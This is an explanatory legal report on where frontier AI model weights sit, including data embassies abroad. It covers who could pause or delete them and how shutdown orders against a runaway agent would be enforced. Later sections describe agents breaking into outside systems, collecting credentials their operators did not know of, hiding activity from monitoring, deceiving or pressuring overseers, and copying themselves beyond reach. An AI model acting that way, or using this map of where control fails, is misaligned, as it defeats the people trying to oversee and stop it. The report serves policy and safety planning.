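Monaco covers about two square kilometers, so a backup data center the recommended 150 kilometers from its main one has to be in another country. Monaco signed an agreement with Luxembourg on July 15, 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it in November 2022. The two countries have since completed the storage arrangements, according to the Luxembourg government.

Monaco's agreement with Luxembourg, the text of which is in Asselborn's *Projet de loi 7957* (2023), is more detailed than Estonia's. The embassy's room is in a data center at Bissen owned by LuxConnect, a company in which Luxembourg holds a majority stake. Officials from Luxembourg or any other foreign country need Monaco's consent to enter. Luxembourg's officials also may not seize Monaco's data remotely, which the Estonian treaty does not directly cover. However, either side can end the agreement with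 only 12 months' notice.

Monaco also has a law that lets its authorities prosecute people who attack the Luxembourg site, according to Monaco Voice's *Monaco Fortifies Digital Security with Luxembourg Data Center Partnership* (2023).

Private companies get little from either agreement. The committee minutes on the Estonian treaty record that private businesses cannot have the same privilege. Monaco's agreement might cover a company, because it defines "Monaco" to include any entity the state designates. But its stated purpose is to protect data that Monaco holds as a sovereign state, and a company selling access to a chatbot would be hard to fit within that purpose.

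### Schemes in the Gulf and India

In 2018, Bahrain passed a law covering foreign customers of cloud companies there, including private customers. It places the data they store under the law and courts of their own country, provided Bahrain's cabinet has approved that country. Weights stored by a foreign developer could plausibly qualify. Internet Policy Review describes Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law, but no foreign government seems to have announced a site there.

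Saudi Arabia published its draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025. The draft would allow data centers to host the "data, applications, infrastructure and services of a foreign entity" under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). It would create three kinds of hub. Only a foreign government, called a guest country in the draft, could operate a Private Hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A company could operate an Extended Hub under the guest country's law. A Virtual Hub would let customers of a local cloud provider place their content under the law of an approved foreign country.

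The lawyer O'Connell points out in *KSA* that the Saudi draft law mentions AI only in its title. But it uses the term "advanced technologies", and its coverage of applications and services seems broad enough to include a running model. Analysts told Computer Weekly that the law could also help Saudi Arabia obtain American AI chips then under export controls.

The consultation on the draft closed in May 2025. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* gave early 2026 as the expected date for a final version. The draft was still under review in June, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), and Internet Policy Review still called it a draft in late August.

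In its 2023 budget, India's government promised to let other countries set up data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat, and Singapore has looked at opening one there. India has also explored putting its own data embassy in the United Arab Emirates. Neither plan appears to have produced a treaty.

| Scheme | Who can use it | Could it hold a frontier model? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
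| Estonia in Luxembourg | The Estonian state | Only if Estonia stored the model itself | In use |
| Monaco in Luxembourg | Monaco's state and entities it designates | Only for state purposes | Set up after approval in 2022 |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Foreign customers of cloud companies | Probably | In force; no government site announced |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Foreign governments and companies | Yes, on the draft's wording | Draft |
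| GIFT City, India | Foreign governments | Undecided | Proposed |
| India in the UAE | The Indian government | Undecided | Under discussion |

More governments may set up data embassies now that drones have hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, in March 2026. Gartner, a company that advises technology buyers, predicts that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have data embassy agreements by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*). Only a few nations have such agreements today.

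Some advocates want data embassies to do more than store records. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* describes sites that would keep government services running and in some cases provide "trusted access to cloud, compute or AI infrastructure".

### Who could pause a model in a data embassy

Suppose Estonia licensed a trillion-weight American model for its ministries and put a copy in the Luxembourg room. Two eight-chip servers could run it, so the room would probably have enough space.

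The treaty protects everything Estonia stores in the room as archives, with no exception for files that someone else has the rights to, so the weights would count as Estonian archives even though they came from San Francisco. The servers would have immunity only if Estonia owned them, because the treaty defines protected equipment as Estonia's property. If Estonia rented them from Amazon, a Luxembourg court might be able to issue an order against them, but nobody could enter the room to carry it out.

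Luxembourg would thus lose the power a host state normally has. It could ask Estonia to pause the model, but Estonia could refuse. Estonia could pause the model at any time by instructing its own staff or by inviting the Luxembourg police in to do it.

The US government's power would depend on how much control the developer had kept. If Estonia could run the model without the developer's help, the US government could apply only indirect pressure, as it could with a French-owned cloud. But if the developer ran the model on Estonia's behalf, the Commerce Department could send the developer the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026, and an engineer in San Francisco could shut down the copy in Luxembourg remotely.

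That command would not violate the treaty, because immunity removes the host state's power over the machines but not the home state's power over the company. Luxembourg promised that its own officials would stay out, and no official of any country would have entered the room, searched it or taken anything. Monaco's stricter agreement would not prohibit the command either, because an engineer working for a private company is not a foreign official. The United States has signed neither agreement, and a treaty generally binds only the countries that have joined it.

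Even Luxembourg might keep some power of this second kind, because Amazon's main European cloud company has its headquarters there. If that company ran the model for Estonia, Luxembourg could order the company to stop without touching the servers. Estonia would object that Luxembourg was evading its promise, but Luxembourg could reply that the treaty protects Estonia's room, equipment, data and communications, not its suppliers.

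| Arrangement | Could the host state pause the model? | Could the guest state? | Could the developer's home state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest state runs its own complete copy | Not without the guest's consent | Yes | Only indirectly, through updates, licenses and chips |
| The developer runs a copy for the guest state | Not by seizing servers; perhaps through a local subsidiary | Yes | Yes, by ordering the developer |
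| A company runs its model in a Saudi hub | Depends on the final law | Probably, if its law governs the hub | Yes, by ordering the company |

The effects of the Saudi proposal could differ greatly depending on the guest country. If the United States were the guest for a hub that Anthropic used, U.S. law would govern both the site and the company, and Saudi Arabia would have agreed not to interfere. If France were the guest, Anthropic could receive a French order to keep a model running and a U.S. order to shut it down. Cloud companies already face this kind of conflict.

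If Estonia instead used released weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, no developer could stop the model. Estonia would be the only government with direct power over that copy, so anyone worried about what the copy was doing would have to persuade Estonia to act.

### Whether the host could cut the power or the network

Luxembourg could physically stop the servers without entering Estonia's room. The treaty defines the protected premises as the space set aside for Estonia, which excludes the generators, cables and switches elsewhere in the building. Luxembourg's state technology agency is responsible for the site.

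Cutting the network connection would clearly break the treaty, because Luxembourg may not subject the room's communications to "any restriction of any kind". The Monaco agreement has a similar rule. Cutting the connection would also achieve little if the site really has no internet link, since the model could keep running for anyone in the room or connected by a private line.

The treaty does not mention electricity, but it requires Luxembourg to provide the room "in full working condition" and protect it from damage, so a deliberate power cut would be hard to defend as lawful. Estonia could take the dispute to arbitration, but the servers could be off for most of a year before arbitrators ruled against Luxembourg. Each country has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and if the appointments are still incomplete after three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of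 Justice to make them.

Luxembourg's best legal argument would rest on the emergency clause. If a model in the room were attacking hospitals, Luxembourg could argue that this was an emergency that required immediate protective measures and endangered safety. Estonia could answer that the clause lets officials enter to deal with dangers such as fire, not to shut down a computer because of what it is doing elsewhere. The wording supports either reading. Monaco's version is narrower. It allows entry only when an emergency requires immediate protection of the room itself, which a model attacking a hospital in another country would not endanger.

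A country's last defense is necessity, a rule of general international law that can excuse breaking a treaty if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A threat to many lives might qualify, but a suspicion that a model had weak safeguards would not.

The host's lawful option would be to end the treaty, but that would take two years with Estonia or one year with Monaco. Meanwhile, the guest could copy the weights to another country in minutes, and it would get its servers back at the end. Countries that plan to host AI models could avoid this problem by writing a shutdown procedure into the agreement before the servers arrive. For example, the agreement could let the host demand a pause after a specified kind of incident and require the guest to carry it out within an hour.

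### Sovereignty abroad or "sovereignty washing"

Mando Rachovitsa, a law scholar at the University of Nottingham, defends the idea behind Estonia's site. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Rachovitsa argues that a country can exercise sovereignty abroad if it combines a specially written treaty with suitable technology. Most debate about digital sovereignty assumes instead that a country can control data effectively only at home. Rachovitsa also argues that diplomatic law, the laws of war and the principle of sovereignty oblige other countries to protect the site from physical and online interference.

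If American agents hacked into the Luxembourg room to delete a model's weights, Estonia could use these duties to argue that the United States had violated its sovereignty, even though Washington never signed the treaty. It is harder to argue that diplomatic law itself protects the room, because Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention does not apply. Estonia would also have much more trouble using the sovereignty argument against an order to an American company, because such an order is not an intrusion into the room.

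Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute, a research organization in Bengaluru, warns in Internet Policy Review that data embassies risk becoming "sovereignty washing", which offers the appearance of independence while relying on foreign technology. Microsoft helped test Estonia's plan, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported its government cloud. Monaco's cloud uses software from the American company VMware, as Digitalisation World's *Government of Monaco adopts a VMware Sovereign Cloud* reports. Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat also objects that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are selling sovereignty to other countries as a commercial service.

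The objection is least convincing for Estonia's original purpose. Estonia owns the servers and the records on them. If Dell refused to sell it another machine, Estonia would still have the pension register, and its staff could move it to another company's equipment. Some poorer countries may also have few good alternatives at home. *Beyond Borders (2025)*, a preprint on data embassies for Africa, cites unreliable electricity as an obstacle to storing data locally.

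For a closed frontier model, the objection is much stronger. A country that keeps a model under its own jurisdiction may still depend on the developer for updates and safeguards, and the developer's government can order the developer to stop providing them. With released weights, the country would avoid most of this dependence but would probably still need American chips.

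## Orders to delete a model instead of pausing it

Deleting a model is permanent unless somebody kept a copy, whereas a paused model can return to service within minutes. The legal grounds for deletion mostly concern where a model came from, not how dangerous it is. For example, a company may have trained the model on data it had no right to use, or the weights may contain somebody else's work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has issued most of the known deletion orders, all involving small, specialized systems. No government appears to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model.

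### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, used to let companies keep what they had built with misused data. The law firm Skadden (2021) notes that earlier settlements allowed Google and Facebook to keep their algorithms, including facial recognition technology.

The first exception was a 2019 FTC order against Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that had used the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent to influence US elections. The order required the firm to destroy "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" derived from the data, according to The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*. The firm had already gone bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

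Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when the FTC acted against it in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition for other businesses. The settlement gave it 90 days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the settlement made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report.

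In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. The law firm Mintz (2024) treats this report as proof that FTC orders have destroyed algorithms. The report is fairly good evidence because the order required a statement under penalty of perjury. But it is the company's own account, and the FTC does not appear to have published any inspection of the servers.

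| Company | Year | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Took Facebook users' data by deception | The data and algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition | Photos, face data and models developed with them |
| WW (Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo | 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' consent | The data and algorithms built on them |
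| Edmodo, an education company | 2023 | Collected children's data without valid consent | The data and algorithms built on them |
| Ring, Amazon's camera company | 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos | Data products, including algorithms, from videos it unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Images and algorithms developed with them |
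| X-Mode, a data broker | 2024 | Sold sensitive location data | The data and products derived from them |

The Rite Aid case is the closest to an order about a dangerous model. According to Mintz, it was the first in which the FTC based this remedy on its power over unfair practices, and the complaint concerned what the system did to shoppers as well as how the company got its data. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete their copies of the images and algorithms. An order against a developer whose model runs on several clouds would need a similar requirement.

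These cases leave it unclear whether the FTC could force an unwilling developer to delete a model, because Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order and the others settled. The law on unfair and deceptive practices does not mention models or algorithms, and no court appears to have decided whether it allows the FTC to order one destroyed.

The FTC may also be losing interest in ordering deletion. Such orders were common under Lina Khan, who led the agency until January 2025, but a later settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas does not require deletion, according to Law360. Mark Meador, a commissioner, said on the day of that settlement that all options were still available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

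### Copyright in the United States

Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can impound allegedly infringing copies during a case. In its final judgment, it can order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that could be used to reproduce them. The section dates from an age of printing plates and film negatives, but a copyright owner could argue that model weights are an infringing copy or the modern equivalent of a printing plate. The New York Times asked for OpenAI's GPT models to be destroyed on this basis when it sued in December 2023. No American court appears to have granted such a request against a large language model.

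A judge would first have to find infringement. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal search company that had copied protected material for AI training and had closed in 2021. The court rejected Ross's defense of fair use, which permits some copying without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The ruling improves the chances of other copyright owners, but it concerns the copies Ross made for training, not whether a model's weights are themselves infringing copies.

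*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows why that difference matters. A group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from those files. It did not require Anthropic to destroy any version of Claude. This follows from the ruling, in which the authors won their claim over the pirated library but lost their claim over training. PPC Land reports that Alsup also relied on the absence of copied text in Claude's answers, so authors who could get a model to reproduce text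 from their books would have a stronger case for deleting its weights.

### London and Munich on what weights contain

Two European courts ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025 and reached different results.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training there, so it dropped its training claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

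Getty's main remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about imports. Someone who knowingly brings pirated DVDs into Britain can infringe copyright even if the DVDs were made abroad. Getty argued that the same rule covered Stable Diffusion's weights, because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright.

Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of the argument on November 4. An "article" can be an electronic file, as Mondaq explains, so weights can count as an import. But she held that these weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained or stored Getty's photographs. A developer can therefore bring a model it trained elsewhere into Britain if the weights hold no copies, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

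On November 11 the Munich I Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the case. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were. The answers contained recognizable lyrics, some word for word.

The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the songs, and that memorization is reproduction under German law. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still counts as a copy of the music. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights a song was, only that the model could reproduce it.

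The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that it did not have to prove that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs (Sookman 2025), whereas GEMA based its case on proof that the lyrics appeared in the model's output. Models also memorize only some works, and the Munich court has since written that not all models memorize their training data. A British court with evidence like GEMA's might find that a model did contain a copy.

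The Munich judges made that remark on July 31, 2026, when they ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator. This time they also judged the training in the United States, under American law. A special German rule gave them jurisdiction over that training, but only collecting societies such as GEMA can use it, not individual authors, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

| Case | Where the training took place | Where the weights were | Result for the weights | Appeal |
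|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI | No evidence of training in the UK | Abroad for the web service; in the UK for downloads | Not an infringing copy | At the Court of Appeal |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Did not decide the claim | Several European sites, one of them in Germany | Contained the lyrics | At the Munich Higher Regional Court |
| GEMA v. Suno | United States | Servers in Germany, among other places | Contained the songs | Judgment not yet final in August 2026 |

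In December 2025 Justice Smith allowed Getty to appeal on what the judge called a "pure question of law", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. OpenAI's case was still pending in August 2026.

### What the European courts could have destroyed

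None of the three rulings required a company to destroy a model. GEMA asked the court to make OpenAI stop, disclose its use of the songs and pay damages, and it won most of that. Each further violation could cost OpenAI up to €250,000. German law also lets copyright owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies, but expressly not when this would be disproportionate. A demand to destroy all of GPT-4o over nine songs would probably fail that test.

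An order to stop can still have nearly the same effect as an order to delete. The Suno judgment forbids the company to store the songs in the model's parameters. Nobody can cleanly remove a song from a model's weights, so Suno would have to retrain the model, buy a license or remove the weights from Germany. OpenAI told the court that a ban on copies in its models would force it to end its service in Germany. The judges refused its request for at least six months to adapt, because OpenAI had known about the problem for over a year and had itself said that training a new model took six months.

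The location of the weights would matter again in enforcing these rulings. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, although the operative part of the ruling doesn't specify a location. On Hogan Lovells' reading, OpenAI could comply with the storage ban by moving the weights to Ireland, but it would still need to keep ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics for people in Germany.

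Getty would have faced the same problem if it had won. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion's weights entered Britain only when someone downloaded them. The web version ran on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably have ended the downloads and kept the web service running.

### Erasure orders under data protection law

European data protection regulators can order companies to erase personal data they have processed unlawfully. In December 2024 the board that coordinates these regulators advised that some models contain personal data, and that regulators could lawfully order a whole model erased if milder measures would not work. No European regulator appears to have ordered this for a frontier model. Italy's orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek stopped the processing of Italians' data but did not require either company to delete model weights.

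In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator went further and ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a smaller model. The model scored customers on how likely they were to have enough money for purchases from Apple. Alipay had built it using data on about 40 million people, which Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had shared without their consent.

A developer might offer to remove only the offending data from the model, a process called machine unlearning. This would be better than deletion if it worked reliably, but current methods often suppress knowledge without removing it, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten facts with a little extra training. Retraining without the data is more certain but far more expensive.

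### Reasons to keep the weights

The weights may be the best evidence in the case. GEMA proved memorization by prompting OpenAI's models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on April 30, 2025, five months before the hearing, but GEMA's lawyers had saved their chats. Saved chats are less reliable when a model's answers vary. In the Suno case, GEMA needed 176 identical prompts to get one of the disputed songs. A defendant who doubts such a result can repeat the test only if the model still exists. Investigators of a serious accident would need the exact version that caused it, along with its settings and logs.

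Officials also sometimes reverse their orders. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) explains that the FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, partly because it now thought the case had burdened AI innovation. Rytr could then sell the feature again. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic could restore the model the next day because it still had the weights.

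Replacing a deleted model would be slow, and the computing alone could cost more than $100 million for a trillion-weight model. Training involves random choices, so even the same data and code would normally produce a slightly different model, and customers would have to repeat their tests.

The law may also forbid deletion. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and its instruction to staff to do so is called a litigation hold. A judge can penalize a company that destroys the evidence, and destroying it to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

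Legal holds can override even strong reasons to delete. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, but the duty to keep new conversations lasted until that September. The *Bartz* settlement let Anthropic keep the pirated files while other legal duties required it to. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order.

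If one American court orders a developer to delete a model and another orders it to preserve the model, the developer can ask the judges to decide which order takes priority. If the orders come from different countries, no court has authority over both. The developer's safest course would be to stop using the weights and ask the authority that wants deletion to wait.

Deletion can still be useful, because someone can steal stored weights or put them back into service, and a company that keeps a model built on stolen data may go on profiting from it. If a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, a court might reasonably decide that the risk of theft outweighs the value of the evidence.

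### Proving that nothing is left

An auditor can check that a file is missing from a particular disk, but cannot prove that no other copy exists. The FTC has relied on sworn statements, and the threat of a perjury charge gives managers a good reason to look carefully. But a manager can honestly swear that the company has deleted every copy it knows about while another copy still exists.

Backups are the copies most likely to survive a deletion order. Older versions may remain in automatic snapshots or on tapes in a vault. Storage software also often removes a deleted file only from its index, leaving the data on the disk until new data overwrites it. Encryption can help because destroying the only key makes every copy locked with that key unreadable, but copies that were already decrypted, such as those in the memory of servers answering users, remain readable.

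Derived models raise a legal difficulty as well as a practical one. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover a fine-tuned version of a forbidden model. It might also cover a smaller model trained on the forbidden model's answers, or even the developer's next flagship if its training data included text the forbidden model wrote. One order could destroy most of a company's products if the phrase is read broadly, or leave a close imitation running if it is read narrowly. A judge should specify which kinds of derived model the order covers, and an inventory of copies would have to record how the models are related.

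Deleting copies held abroad depends on someone else's cooperation. An American court can order a developer to delete a copy in Stockholm and to instruct its cloud host to do the same. If the copy belongs to a foreign customer or sits in a data embassy, the court may get only written confirmation that the developer requested deletion. If the public has already downloaded the weights, a deletion order can end the developer's own use of the model but cannot destroy the model.

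### An order of choice

A pause should normally come before deletion. It stops the immediate harm and is easy to reverse, and officials can order one before they know whether the fault lies in the weights, the safeguards or the way one customer used the model.

If the danger lasts, or the developer can't be trusted to leave the model off, a court could order the weights moved into sealed storage. The developer would keep one or two encrypted copies on machines with no network connection and delete the rest. The drives needed to hold a trillion-weight model would fit in a safe. The court could have the decryption key split between the developer and a court-appointed custodian, so that neither could unlock the files alone. It could also record each file's hash to detect later changes. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act already lets judges impound disputed copies during a copyright case.

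The last copy of the weights should not be deleted until appeals have ended, no litigation hold applies and investigators have finished with it. Even then, the court would need a reason why sealed storage is not enough, such as a serious risk of theft or a victim's right to have personal data erased.

If a copy of the weights is exposed, for example because thieves have broken into a data center, the developer should erase that copy immediately, provided that a sealed copy is safe elsewhere.

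## Carrying out a shutdown order and checking that it worked

The June 2026 shutdown depended on the companies' cooperation. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating actions American officials could take if companies did not cooperate, from watching the model closely to cutting a data center's grid power.

### Finding someone who can act

An order has no effect until it reaches someone with the right access. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given way of stopping a system. The intervention owner may not be the developer, or even the company that owns the equipment. Before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action, how to contact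 them, and how to check the result.

A government needs contact details for people who can act on a shutdown order quickly, because a letter that reaches a company's lawyers late on a Friday has no effect until they find an engineer on duty. The right contact depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a hosted chatbot, the developer can close the account. If an agent has left its test environment without the developer noticing, several companies may need to act at once.

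The actors and reasons for failure below come from Colgan and colleagues' ladder. The third column adds the closest legal instruments in US law.

| Action | Who acts | What could compel them | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model | Developer, or the company using the model | Very little; California's SB 53 requires incident reports | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
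| Disconnect the model from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud host | An injunction | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Stop the model | Developer | An injunction, or export controls as in June | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Close the facility | Data center operator | A court order or search warrant | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised; courts take time |
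| Cut the network | Internet carriers, exchanges, data center operator | Separate court orders; wartime powers | Officials miss a connection, or the law does not clearly apply |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | A slow court order; no clear emergency power | Backup power, or computing outside the United States |

Colgan and colleagues intend the last action, cutting the power, for a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, when no developer can shut down the software. Officials might disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization. If a system could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials could detect it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not work.

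They list five reasons an order to cut power could fail. For example, the hardware may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, or it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply.

### Monitoring, credentials and the model itself

Developers can take the first three actions without waiting for a government. OpenAI overhauled its response procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company now uses one AI system to monitor others and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software can react much faster than an official can sign an order. But OpenAI would decide what counts as severe, and a false alarm could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

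Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. Revoking them can stop an agent from sending emails, spending money or renting servers while leaving the model available to everyone else. Revocation works only if somebody has a complete list of the agent's credentials, and Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

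Stopping the model itself is the most familiar demand, and the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on it. But all three measures can fail together. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is already acting on its own. The monitoring tools may be compromised. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures may not be independent, because a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. A government can reduce the risk of slow agreement by deciding in advance who judges whether control has been lost, and on what evidence. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals deal with who should decide but neglect how to carry out the decision.

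### When the developer cannot stop the copy

Colgan and colleagues' main example is a hacking firm that runs a fine-tuned copy of licensed weights in rented data center space. Over several weeks, its agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts demanding payment. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If a court orders the developer to stop the model, the developer can shut down every copy it controls and truthfully report that it has complied, while an agent keeps running on a copy it doesn't control. The court then has to issue a second order to the firm operating the agent or the data center hosting it.

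To shut down a model running in rented data center space, officials would need the name of the firm running it, the building's address and a judge with authority over the firm or the data center's operator. The order should identify what to stop by the firm's account and the cabinets it rents, because the data center's staff may not recognize the original model's name, and a hash of the original files will not match a fine-tuned version. It should also say whether the operator must preserve the disks, since investigators will want them.

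To save time, the first order can require the developer to hand over its list of licensees and cloud hosts within an hour or two, notify them of the order, and suspend the license. Suspending the license would not switch anything off, but it would make it harder for the licensee to claim a right to keep running the model.

A large cloud host is an easier target for a second order. Officials could order Amazon to stop running a named model on Bedrock in every region, though this would not stop copies that customers had installed themselves on rented servers.

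The data center in the example has done nothing illegal, but American courts can sometimes make an innocent company help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialed from two telephones. Investigators needed the company's help, and the burden on the company was small.

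Disconnecting one customer's cabinets would be a similar burden, but closing a whole building would be far heavier. The operator could contest such an order, as Apple did in 2016 when a judge told it to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the demand before an appeal court ruled. The Act also doesn't by itself give a judge grounds to shut down a model, so somebody must first bring a valid case against the firm or the developer.

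### Closing the building

Unlike a power company, a data center's operator can switch off a single customer's equipment, and many data centers have an emergency control that disconnects a whole room from both the grid and the batteries. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

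Police with a search warrant could seize the servers. A judge can issue a warrant within hours and without hearing from the owner, but needs evidence of a crime. Most computer crimes require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. If nobody at the firm meant the agent to break into hospital computers, the firm's lawyers could argue that the break-ins were not a crime until someone learned of them and let them continue.

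Officials can also seize the wrong machines. In June 2011, FBI agents looking for one customer's servers took three racks from a Virginia data center where the Swiss company DigitalOne rented space, and several unrelated websites went offline. Hundreds of other customers may use the same building as an AI model, and sometimes the same chips, so officials would need the operator's help even if they had the right to enter without it.

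### Cutting the network

A large data center usually buys connections from several carriers. It may also connect directly to an internet exchange, a site where networks pass traffic to each other. An order to cut the building off has to reach all of these companies, because one remaining connection can keep it online.

Courts have some precedent for acting against a network of computers. In April 2011, a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers to steal banking details. The government's servers then sent the program a command to stop running. Investigators had already identified the servers and domain names and had plenty of evidence of fraud. In an AI emergency, they might have to apply for an order before they knew how the data center was connected or whether anyone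 had broken the law.

The president's wartime power over communications could make some of the court applications unnecessary. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the entire global internet in response to an AI that has already spread around the world. Shutting down the internet to stop a model in one building in Virginia would do far more damage than pressing the emergency button inside.

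### Who controls the electricity

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while state commissions regulate the utilities that deliver power to most customers. A utility can disconnect a customer who does not pay or whose equipment is dangerous, usually after giving notice. It has no standard procedure for disconnecting a customer who pays every bill but whose computers are attacking a hospital in another state. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of harm done thousands of miles away.

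Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, one of two emergency powers in the Act that might seem useful for enforcing a shutdown order, lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Energy Department has used emergency authority under the Act to keep coal plants open, which maintains the electricity supply rather than cutting anyone off.

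During a heat wave in summer 2026, the department let the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator serving an area from Montana to Louisiana, push data centers onto their backup generators. It had issued six similar authorizations since May for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for much of the eastern United States, according to Spotlight PA (2026). So federal officials can already help move a data center off the grid. But the department issues these orders to save electricity for other customers, and it expects the data centers to keep running.

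Section 215A applies when the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because a malicious act over a computer network threatens the power system. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect the grid. If an AI agent were attacking power stations, the secretary could argue that disconnecting the data center running it was one of those measures. Section 215A would not cover an agent that attacked only banks. The orders last up to 15 days unless the secretary renews them. No president appears to have used the power.

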